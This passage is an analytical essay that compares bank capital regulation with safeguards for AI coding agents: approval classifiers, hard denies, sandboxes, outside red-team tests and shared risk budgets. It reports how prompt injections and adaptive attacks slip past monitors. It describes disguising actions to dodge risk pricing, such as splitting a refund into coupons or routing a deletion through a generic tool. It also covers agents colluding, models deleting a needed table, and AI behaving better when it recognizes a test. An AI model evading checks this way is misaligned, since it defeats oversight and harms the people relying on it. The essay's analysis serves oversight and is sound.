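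The European Union still lets banks use their own models for loans, but it added the floor. Its amended Capital Requirements Regulation has applied since January 2025, with a floor that started at 50%, is 55% for 2026 and rises to 72.5% in 2030. In the Committee's example, a 55% floor gives 77, compared with the bank's own total of 76, so the floor would have changed almost nothing so far. The EU has separately postponed the new trading rules twice, most recently in 2025, to January 2027.

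In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Output floor* describes the same comparison between a bank's own result and 72.5% of the standardized one. In January 2025 the authority moved the start of the new rules to January 2027, with the full floor due in 2030. The Basel Committee's timetable is faster, with a floor of 65% for 2026 and 72.5% from January 2028, although supervisors may limit the increase in a bank's risk-weighted assets to 25% until then.

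A US rule without any models for loans would still comply with the Basel standard, because the Basel Committee allows a country to use only standardized approaches. But a large bank could then face quite different rules in the EU and the United States. A lower PD would still reduce its required capital in the EU, until the bank reached the floor, but not in the United States. The US risk weight for a corporate loan would still depend partly on the company's assessed creditworthiness, which leaves some room for judgment.

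### When every bank follows the same rule

If regulators set a standardized risk weight wrong, the error applies to every bank. Suppose the correct risk weight for a type of bond is 60%, but the rule gives it 20%. A bank with capital of 8 could then hold 500 of these bonds instead of 167. If the bonds lose 2% of their value, the bank loses 10 and fails. If ten banks have bought as many bonds as the rule allows, all ten fail together. If each had used its own model and only one had made this mistake, one bank would have failed.

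This is the strongest argument for keeping some variety in banks' estimates. It resembles Daníelsson's warning about shared risk models, except that here the error comes from the regulator. A risk weight that is too low also encourages banks to buy the asset, so their holdings become more alike even if they started out different.

However, banks' own models are less varied than the argument assumes. Banks learn from many of the same past prices and defaults, and they all gain from underestimating risk. Across 45 banks in Germany, IRB estimates were too low on average, so the models' errors didn't cancel out. A regulator can also correct a bad standardized weight with one change, provided someone notices it in time.

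An output floor preserves some of the variety. A bank whose own model gives the bonds a weight of 60% keeps that weight in its total, because the floor of 14.5% (72.5% of the 20% standardized weight) is only a minimum. But such a bank has little reason to ask for permission to use its model, since it would need less capital under the standardized approach. The floor therefore gives the least protection when the standardized weights are too low.

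### Fixed limits on coding agents

An output floor works differently when the decision is yes or no. Suppose an approval system allows any action with an estimated risk below 5%, and a fixed table assigns a risk of 8% to deletions outside the project. With a 72.5% floor, the system must treat the risk of such a deletion as at least 5.8%, so it blocks the deletion even if the critic estimates a risk of 0.1%. For an action with a risk of 3% in the table, the floor is 2.2%, which is below the threshold, so the decision still depends on the critic's estimate.

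An agent's floor bans certain actions outright, whereas a bank's floor makes lending more expensive. In this example, the agent's floor bans every action in the table with a risk of about 6.9% or more.

Claude Code has such a list, although the list isn't calculated from risk figures. Anthropic uses the term "hard denies" for actions that auto mode's classifier may never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, and companies can add their own. To take such an action, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule limits only what the classifier may approve, much as a ban on using banks' own risk models for shares doesn't stop banks from buying shares.

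Hard denies still depend on the classifier to recognize the action, whereas the operating system enforces a sandbox. A program without network access can't upload a password, however harmless the command looks. But a Codex agent can ask Auto-review for permission to act outside its sandbox, so the sandbox is a floor only for actions the agent isn't allowed to request.

Users also write fixed rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule permitting some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules permitted nearly any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so for users who wrote them, the classifier is stricter than the fixed rule it replaces.

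The Basel Committee sets the floor for banks, which cannot lower it. For coding agents, the developer sets the standard limits and the customer can adjust many of them. Neither the developer nor the customer is an outsider, because both want the agent to get its work done. Their limits can still be useful, since both also suffer if an agent destroys something valuable.

No common AI agent product seems to set a minimum risk estimate for actions outside the sandbox, which would be the equivalent of the minimum PD. Such a minimum would have no effect on a single yes-or-no decision. If the threshold is 5%, for example, raising a lower estimate to a minimum of 0.1% would not change the decision.

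### The same borrowers at many banks

Supervisors can also ask many banks to estimate the risk of the same portfolio, so differences in the estimates can't come from differences in what the banks own.

In 2013, the Basel Committee compared the risk estimates that 32 large international banks gave for the same governments, banks and companies. It then calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change if the bank used the group's typical risk weights. Assuming a starting ratio of 10%, the ratios of the most extreme banks would have risen or fallen by about 2 percentage points. For 22 of the 32 banks, the change would have been less than one point. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were.

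A difference of two percentage points is large. A bank that reports a capital ratio of 10% might have 8% by the group's standards, and investors comparing it with another bank would not know. The Basel Committee later cited studies of this kind when it introduced the output floor, calling the variation in risk-weighted assets unacceptably wide. Some of the differences may still have been reasonable, because banks had little data on borrowers that almost never default.

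In the EU, banks with approved models must take part in regular exercises that the European Banking Authority organizes. National supervisors must investigate banks whose estimates are unusually low, and can require corrections. EU law also prohibits supervisors from pushing banks toward a preferred method or causing herd behavior. This caution makes sense because if supervisors questioned every bank whose estimate was below the median, banks would learn to stay close to it, and their estimates would become more similar without becoming more accurate.

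A test for AI agents can avoid part of this problem because its makers usually know which actions are dangerous. The test can therefore show which risk estimates are wrong, whereas comparing banks' estimates shows only that they differ. But developers can tune a system to the test once they have seen it.

Trajectory Labs' tests of auto mode and Auto-review come close to a common-portfolio exercise. Trajectory Labs ran both products through the same 72 scenarios with the same browser tools, and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. It had developed the attacks against an older Claude model that was not among those tested. The tests did not include the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions.

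The exercise was also narrower than the banks', covering only prompt injections and not vague instructions, where auto mode has the most trouble. Anthropic commissioned it and published the results, which favored its product. Nothing in the published method suggests that the comparison was rigged. But a company can choose not to publish a test that goes badly, while a bank can't withdraw from a supervisor's exercise when its estimates turn out too low.

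Apollo Research has run a comparison closer in form to the banks'. Sixteen language models rated the severity of coding agents' behavior from 1 to 10, using three datasets and five kinds of failure, according to a summary beside its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). Such a test can reveal models that miss dangers and models that generally rate severity too low. But it measures general-purpose models given a monitoring task, and a finished product may use different instructions and receive different information.

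### The European Central Bank's review of models

A comparison shows that a bank's estimate is unusual but not why. To find out, an examiner has to look at the data and the choices behind the model.

The European Central Bank carried out the largest examination of this kind between 2016 and 2021. Its staff and national supervisors conducted 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, found more than 5,000 shortcomings and required the banks to correct them. The corrections raised the risk-weighted assets calculated with the models by about 12%, or €275 billion. At the 8% minimum, that means about €22 billion of additional capital. The banks could keep using the models, in many cases subject to conditions.

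If the errors had been random, correcting them should have lowered about as many estimates as it raised. The large net increase therefore suggests that the errors mostly favored the banks. It isn't proof, because examiners look harder for low estimates than for high ones, and some of the increase may reflect the safety margin that supervisors often demand where data are poor.

The review took five years and needed access to each bank's records, and it worked because the supervisor could demand changes. The models had already been through the approval process that Basel II required, so supervisors had missed or tolerated many of the shortcomings the first time.

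### Model-risk guidance in the United States

US regulators issued broader guidance in 2011, known as SR 11-7, which covered all the models a bank relies on. Its central idea was effective challenge, meaning that people with enough expertise, independence and influence should question a model and be able to get it changed.

The guidance had been in place for nine months when JPMorgan approved the new VaR model, but it did not prevent the London Whale losses. At the time, the bank was using 40 VaR models that its own validation group had rejected but lacked the influence to stop.

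In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, validation, continued monitoring and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with what happened. Under it, banks should take more care with models that affect large or important decisions than with minor ones. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while the earlier guidance applied to all banks.

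The new guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Under the guidance, a bank with an urgent business need may also use a model before validating it, ideally with limits on its use. JPMorgan's London office could have called its situation urgent in early 2012, because it was over its VaR limit.

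In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." Other AI models are still covered. At a bank that uses AI agents, the guidance would probably apply to a small neural network that estimates the probability of harm from a proposed action, but probably not to an approval classifier built from a language model, even if the classifier made the same decision.

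The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that a bank's general duties to manage risk still apply to the excluded tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out what those duties mean for AI agents. As of July 2026, the regulators planned to ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI but had not yet done so, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

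Much of the guidance would suit approval classifiers. It tells banks to consider what happens when several models rely on the same data or assumptions, a risk that also arises when many agents share one classifier. It also tells them to test models they buy, even when the seller keeps the details secret. A bank that uses Claude Code or Codex can't inspect how Anthropic or OpenAI trained the classifier, but it could test the classifier on its own systems.

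### Outside tests of approval classifiers

Apollo Research's work on auto mode is the closest a coding agent's approval classifier has come to an outside examination. In its two-week pilot, Apollo inserted attacks into coding sessions and used existing monitoring benchmarks and tests in which an attacking model adapts to the monitor.

Besides individual misses, Apollo Research identified design questions that a false-negative rate doesn't settle. One is when the classifier should step in. Suppose an agent writes a script that deletes a database, then runs it an hour later. Blocking the script when it is written may interrupt harmless work, since it might be for a test system. Waiting until the agent runs it leaves only one chance to prevent the damage, and the command may look harmless by then. Another question is how much context the classifier should see, since more context makes each check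 slower and more expensive.

After Anthropic changed the classifier in response, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. This is a much better check than repeating the original attacks, because a developer can fix known cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but the 7% figure may be slightly too favorable because it includes attacks that Anthropic had seen. If the old version also missed 12% of the withheld attacks, and the new version caught half of those but missed 2% of the ones the old version caught, the new miss rate on withheld attacks would be about 7.8%. That is close to 7%, which supports Anthropic's view that the improvement was general. Anthropic also warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do without prompting.

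Neither company reports how many harmless actions the new version blocked. This number is important because a classifier can reduce its miss rate simply by blocking more. The extra information that Anthropic gave the classifier, such as whether a code repository is public, could reduce both kinds of error, but the published results don't show whether it did.

Apollo had far less power than a bank supervisor. It recommended changes, and Anthropic decided to make them. Apollo plans to repeat such tests when developers release new monitors or when more capable models raise the risk, but it depends on developers to invite it. It also sells its own monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with AI companies and in showing that monitors need improvement.

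OpenAI has also allowed in outside examiners. One of them, the evaluation group METR, reported gaps in October 2026 in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

The table below compares the two fields. The entries for AI agents refer to Claude Code and Codex.

| Check | Banks | AI agents | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor under the estimate | Required in the EU, and in the UK from 2027 | Partial: sandboxes | Voluntary |
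| Minimum values for inputs | Required under the Basel standard | Absent | None |
| Decisions that no model may make | Required | Partial: hard denies | Voluntary |
| Comparison on identical cases | Required in the EU | Partial: a few shared tests | Voluntary |
| Outside examination of the model | Required | Partial: Apollo Research and METR | Voluntary |
| Official guidance on model risk | Present, but not binding | Absent: SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI | None |
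| Automatic penalty after bad outcomes | Required for trading models | Absent | None |

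## Capital for losses and risk budgets for AI actions

The checks described so far try to prevent or correct underestimates of risk. Another approach is to limit the damage an underestimate can do. Bank capital does this by absorbing losses the bank didn't foresee, and in 2026 several researchers proposed something similar for AI agents.

### Buffers and gates

Bank capital mainly absorbs losses after they happen, while a risk critic blocks actions that would cause them. A low risk estimate therefore has different effects in the two cases.

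Suppose a bank should hold capital of 8 against its loans, but a low risk estimate lets it hold 6. If the loans lose 8, capital covers three quarters of the loss and the bank's creditors bear the rest. Now suppose a critic should block an action that would cause a loss of 8, but underestimates the risk and approves it. The whole loss occurs, and no money has been set aside to cover it.

When a gate works, however, the harm never happens. That makes it the better choice for harm that money can't repair.

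A risk budget is a gate that keeps a running total. Each action it approves uses up part of a fixed budget, depending on the action's estimated harm, and the agent must stop when the budget is gone.

### A reserve that runs out too late

Suppose an agent deletes old files for a company and has a risk budget of $1,000 a month. Each deletion has an expected cost of $20, because somebody may still need the file. If this cost is estimated correctly, the agent stops after 50 deletions. If it is estimated at $10, the agent stops after 100, with expected losses of $2,000, but the account still shows that it spent $1,000. If the company had set aside $1,000 in cash to pay for losses, the cash would cover only half of the expected losses.

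The budget still limits the damage better than a fixed threshold would. If a critic blocked any deletion with an estimated cost above $15, it would block all of these deletions if the estimates were correct, but allow an unlimited number if the estimates were $10.

A budget also makes the error easier to find. After 50 deletions, the account shows $500 but the expected losses are $1,000. Someone who compared the account with actual losses could raise the charges, much as regulators raise a bank's multiplier after a poor backtest. This works only if people notice the losses soon enough.

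Estimates that are right on average don't solve the problem if the agent can choose among actions. Suppose every deletion still has an expected loss of $20, but the estimate is $10 for half of them and $30 for the other half. An agent that picks only deletions estimated at $10 can make 100 of them with a total estimated loss of $1,000, but the expected loss is $2,000.

### One budget for many agents

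In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a shared budget for all of a company's agents. In their main example, 50 agents buy supplies, and each may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate a total loss of $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompts every agent to buy at once, each order is within the agent's limit, but together the orders can put far more than $250,000 at risk.

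The budget works as follows:

1. An agent proposes an order. A trusted program outside the agent's control identifies the type of action. If it can't tell, it uses the most expensive type that fits.
2. The program calculates a charge, which is a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund or cancellation. In the experiment, the actual loss should exceed the charge only 5% of the time.
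3. The program adds the charge to the amounts already used in three accounts, one for the agent, one for its group of tasks and one for the whole company. If any total would exceed its budget, the program refuses the order.
4. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three accounts at once, so two agents can't use the same part of the budget.
5. If the order goes through, the charge stays in the accounts. If the agent cancels the order, the program releases the charge.

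In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, the company loses 25% of an order's value on average, and the charge is 52% of that value. A typical order of $15,000 therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, which has room for 32 such orders. On average, the company loses a total of $120,000 on those 32 orders, or 48% of the limit.

The simulation compared this budget with separate limits on each agent, using 300 runs for each setup. The table gives the average loss as a multiple of what the company can tolerate.

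| Number of agents | Separate limits | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 1 | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With 50 agents, losses exceeded the limit in every run under separate limits and in none under the shared budget. Stopping all agents once losses reached the limit worked less well than the shared budget. Losses then averaged 1.03 times the limit even if the company saw each loss immediately, and 2.2 times the limit if losses took as long to appear as the buying rush lasted.

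The shared budget blocked a lot of useful work during the rush. It allowed all the ordinary orders beforehand but only 14% of those during the rush, and ordinary orders then had to wait until the budget was renewed. Doubling the budget allowed more orders, but losses exceeded the limit in up to 33% of runs.

### What the shared budget guarantees

The program guarantees that the charges never add up to more than the budget. Actual losses stay within the limit only if the charges are high enough. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested three ways in which they could be too low:

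| Error in the charges | Runs in which losses exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Every charge is half the correct amount | 32% |
| Agents working together pass off final payments as refundable | 77% |
| The price alert also reduces the share of an order's value that the company can recover, from 75% to 25% | 59% |

Halving the charges did less damage than one might expect because they included a large safety margin. A halved charge was 26% of an order's value, still slightly above the average loss of 25%. When recoveries fell, the average loss rose to 75% while the full charge stayed at 52%.

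The program could raise its charges when it detected a shared cause, but it would have to do so almost immediately. If detection took a tenth of the rush, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs. If it took a fifth, detection didn't help.

A single cause can realistically affect many agents at once. In existing records from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, the same planted instruction led an average of 84% of agents to take the same kind of outside action, even though their tasks differed. Excessive charges are a smaller problem because people soon notice agents refusing to work. When charges were four times the correct level, the agents carried out only 5% of the proposed spending.

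### A price for each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows more directly from insurance. A runtime, the software that carries out an agent's actions, compares each action with a safer alternative, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. If the estimated extra risk plus a safety margin fits within the remaining reserve, the runtime subtracts that amount and issues a permit for that exact action. Otherwise it takes the safer alternative or asks a person. The permit becomes invalid if the relevant circumstances change before the action runs. The runtime doesn't return the amount to the reserve when an action turns out to be harmless.

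Chen calls the reserve "capital", but the runtime never uses it to pay for a loss. Like Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget, it only determines whether an action may proceed, unless an insurer sets aside real money to match it.

A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), proves that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the true prices of all approved actions will add up to no more than the original reserve. The runtime never subtracts an estimated price larger than what remains of the reserve, so the estimates can't add up to more than the original reserve. If every estimate is at least as high as the true price, the true prices can't exceed the reserve either.

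The difficulty is making sure that every estimate is high enough. To get 95% confidence over 100 actions, Chen's method allows each estimate a 0.05% chance of being too low. Confirming that error rate would take about 6,000 independent, comparable actions with no underestimates. The usual way to set the margin in each estimate uses past errors and assumes that future actions will resemble past ones. As Chen acknowledges, this assumption generally fails when the agent's choices depend on the estimates. An agent that prefers actions with low estimates will tend to choose those whose risk the runtime underestimates.

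Chen also found two ways to get a low price by changing the form of an action:

- A $500 refund had a price of 675, so a reserve of 500 was too small for it. Ten $50 coupons were free because each was small enough to need no reserve, and the customer still received $500.
- Deleting a database table normally had a price of 1,000. When the same command went through a general-purpose database tool, the price fell to 230 and the deletion went ahead.

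Banks under Basel I used a similar trick when they held mortgages through a swap to reduce their capital requirement. Chen closed one gap by adding up a customer's payments before pricing them, and the other by checking what a database command does. The second fix covers only the commands in the test, and other ways of disguising a command may still work.

In a live test, three language models worked on a real database. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a reserve of 500, the runtime prevented all the losses in 30 runs across two tasks. This is a weak test of the prices, because deleting the table was priced at about 6,400 and a much lower price would have given the same result. With a reserve of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third in two of five. The reserve limits how much risk an agent may take, but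 it doesn't stop a mistake whose price is within the reserve.

### Collateral for agent services

Some proposals do include money to pay for losses. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment standard for agents that handle customers' money. In its example, a user asks an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. An underwriter, a company that agrees to cover the risk, charges the user a premium of $0.20 and requires the agent's provider to deposit $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the agreement covers, the user gets compensation up to an agreed limit. The provider can lose its collateral, and the underwriter pays the rest.

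The collateral depends on the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure. For a simulation, Hua and colleagues used this formula:

collateral = M / (1 + e^(−s × (p − m)))

M is the amount of money the agent handles and p is the estimated chance of losing it. At p = m, the collateral is half of M, and s determines how quickly the collateral changes with p around that point. The premium, before a markup for costs and profit, is p × (M − collateral).

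Suppose the agent handles $1,000, the true chance of losing it all is 10%, m is 10% and s is 50. The next table compares a correct estimate with one that is half the true value.

| | Estimate of 10% | Estimate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | $500 | $76 |
| Premium before markup | $50 | $46 |
| Underwriter's actual expected loss | $50 | $92 |

Halving the estimate cuts the collateral by 85%, because the formula changes steeply near the midpoint. The user still gets full compensation if the underwriter can pay. The party that made the low estimate bears the cost, so it has a better reason to be accurate than a bank that saves capital by underestimating risk.

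Competition could weaken that incentive, because an agent's provider would rather deposit $76 than $500 and so would prefer the underwriter with the lowest estimate. The lowest estimate is also the most likely to be too low, which is the winner's curse again. An underwriter that wins business this way could run out of money, so it needs its own capital, and someone has to estimate how much.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting the penalties an agent can owe under its contracts based on its safety test scores. The weakest of three scores sets the limit, and the scores decline over time unless the agent retakes the tests. Baxi proves that the penalties can't exceed the limit. But if the agent behaves worse in use than in the tests, the limit will be too high, and a contract's penalty may be smaller than the harm it is meant to cover.

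### The argument that agents can't have capital

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that nothing can do for agents what capital does for banks. The authors work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They give three reasons:

- Harms of different kinds don't add up. An agent might leak customer records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation in the same session. No defensible exchange rate turns these into one total, so no single reserve can be the right size for all of them.
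- Safeguards don't combine like money. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source, but extra human review can't replace a missing backup. Safeguards also have diminishing returns. In one simulation, an additional unit of review reduced a measure of extreme losses by $4,056 at first and by only $589 once there was already a lot of review.
- Nobody can make good an irreversible harm afterward. A reserve doesn't make leaked data secret again.

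They conclude that developers must make the worst actions impossible. They prove that no amount of review or ability to undo actions can bring the risk of irreversible harm within an acceptable limit. However, they assume that review can't stop an irreversible action, and a reviewer or classifier that checks actions before they run can do so.

In an earlier simulation in the same work, review could stop such actions, and enough review brought the risk below the chosen limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 sessions. But review alone could not bring the risk below 0.066%, or about 660 catastrophes in a million sessions. The numbers are invented, but the simulation is a better argument than the proof for banning the worst actions, because it shows how a small error rate adds up when agents are widely used.

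### Where a buffer can work

Agents could have an equivalent of capital for harms that money can compensate, so the claim that they have none is too strong. Nagaraj and Lee count a payment that nobody can reverse as irreversible harm, and in their simulation a typical one is $80,000. A reserve of that size could still repay the customer in full. Bank capital similarly makes the bank's owners bear the loss on a bad loan instead of its depositors, though it doesn't recover the loan.

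Even permanent harm can be insurable. Hua and colleagues point to liability insurance for doctors, which can pay a patient even if an injury from a medical error never heals, and performance bonds for builders, which pay the customer if the builder doesn't finish the job. Putting a price on an injury involves a value judgment, as Nagaraj and Lee say, but courts and insurers regularly make such judgments. A buffer can therefore help if people accept money as compensation and the amount is small enough for someone to pay. It can't compensate people killed by a disaster, and no company could pay for a disaster that ruins a whole economy.

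Nagaraj and Lee calculate a capital-like reserve for financial losses that agents can recover from. In their simulation, an agent operating alone needs a reserve of $2,245. In a group of 256 agents that fail independently, each needs $153, because they rarely have large losses at the same time. If all 256 use the same underlying model, each needs $782. An operator that wrongly assumed independent failures would hold about a fifth of the necessary reserve, even if it estimated each agent's own risk correctly.

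### Capital requirements for AI developers

Another proposal would require AI developers to hold capital against misalignment, the risk that their models pursue goals nobody intended. A company would need little capital for a narrow model whose outputs can be formally checked, and much more for a very capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify. Capital is expensive, so developers would have a financial reason to make their models safer, and investors would pay less for companies with riskier models.

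One objection is that banks hold capital because their business directly exposes other people to financial losses. People who worry about misalignment are mostly concerned about extinction or lost livelihoods, and a developer's reserve would do little about either. One reply is that financial pressure is among the few tools policymakers have, so requiring a reserve could be worthwhile as an incentive even if it never compensated anyone. Fines would also be an incentive, but developers might not set money aside for fines they hoped to avoid. Regulators could instead place the requirement on companies that use AI, so that those companies would prefer safer models.

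The incentive depends on how well someone can measure misalignment. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and must hold capital equal to 5% of revenue for a model rated moderately risky, or 25% for one rated highly risky. Moving to the lower rating would reduce its requirement by $2 billion, whether or not the model became safer. Independent raters would help, but they might still make mistakes, as supervisors did when they approved bank models that underestimated risk. Raters would also face a problem that bank supervisors don't. As Nagaraj and Lee point out, an AI system that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in use.

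A requirement based only on revenue would be much harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't reward a developer for making safer models. Colliard's solution for banks was to make the requirement less sensitive to reported risk. With rates of 10% and 15% in the example above, the better rating would save the developer $500 million instead of $2 billion. That would reduce the temptation to manipulate the rating, but also the reward for actually making models safer.
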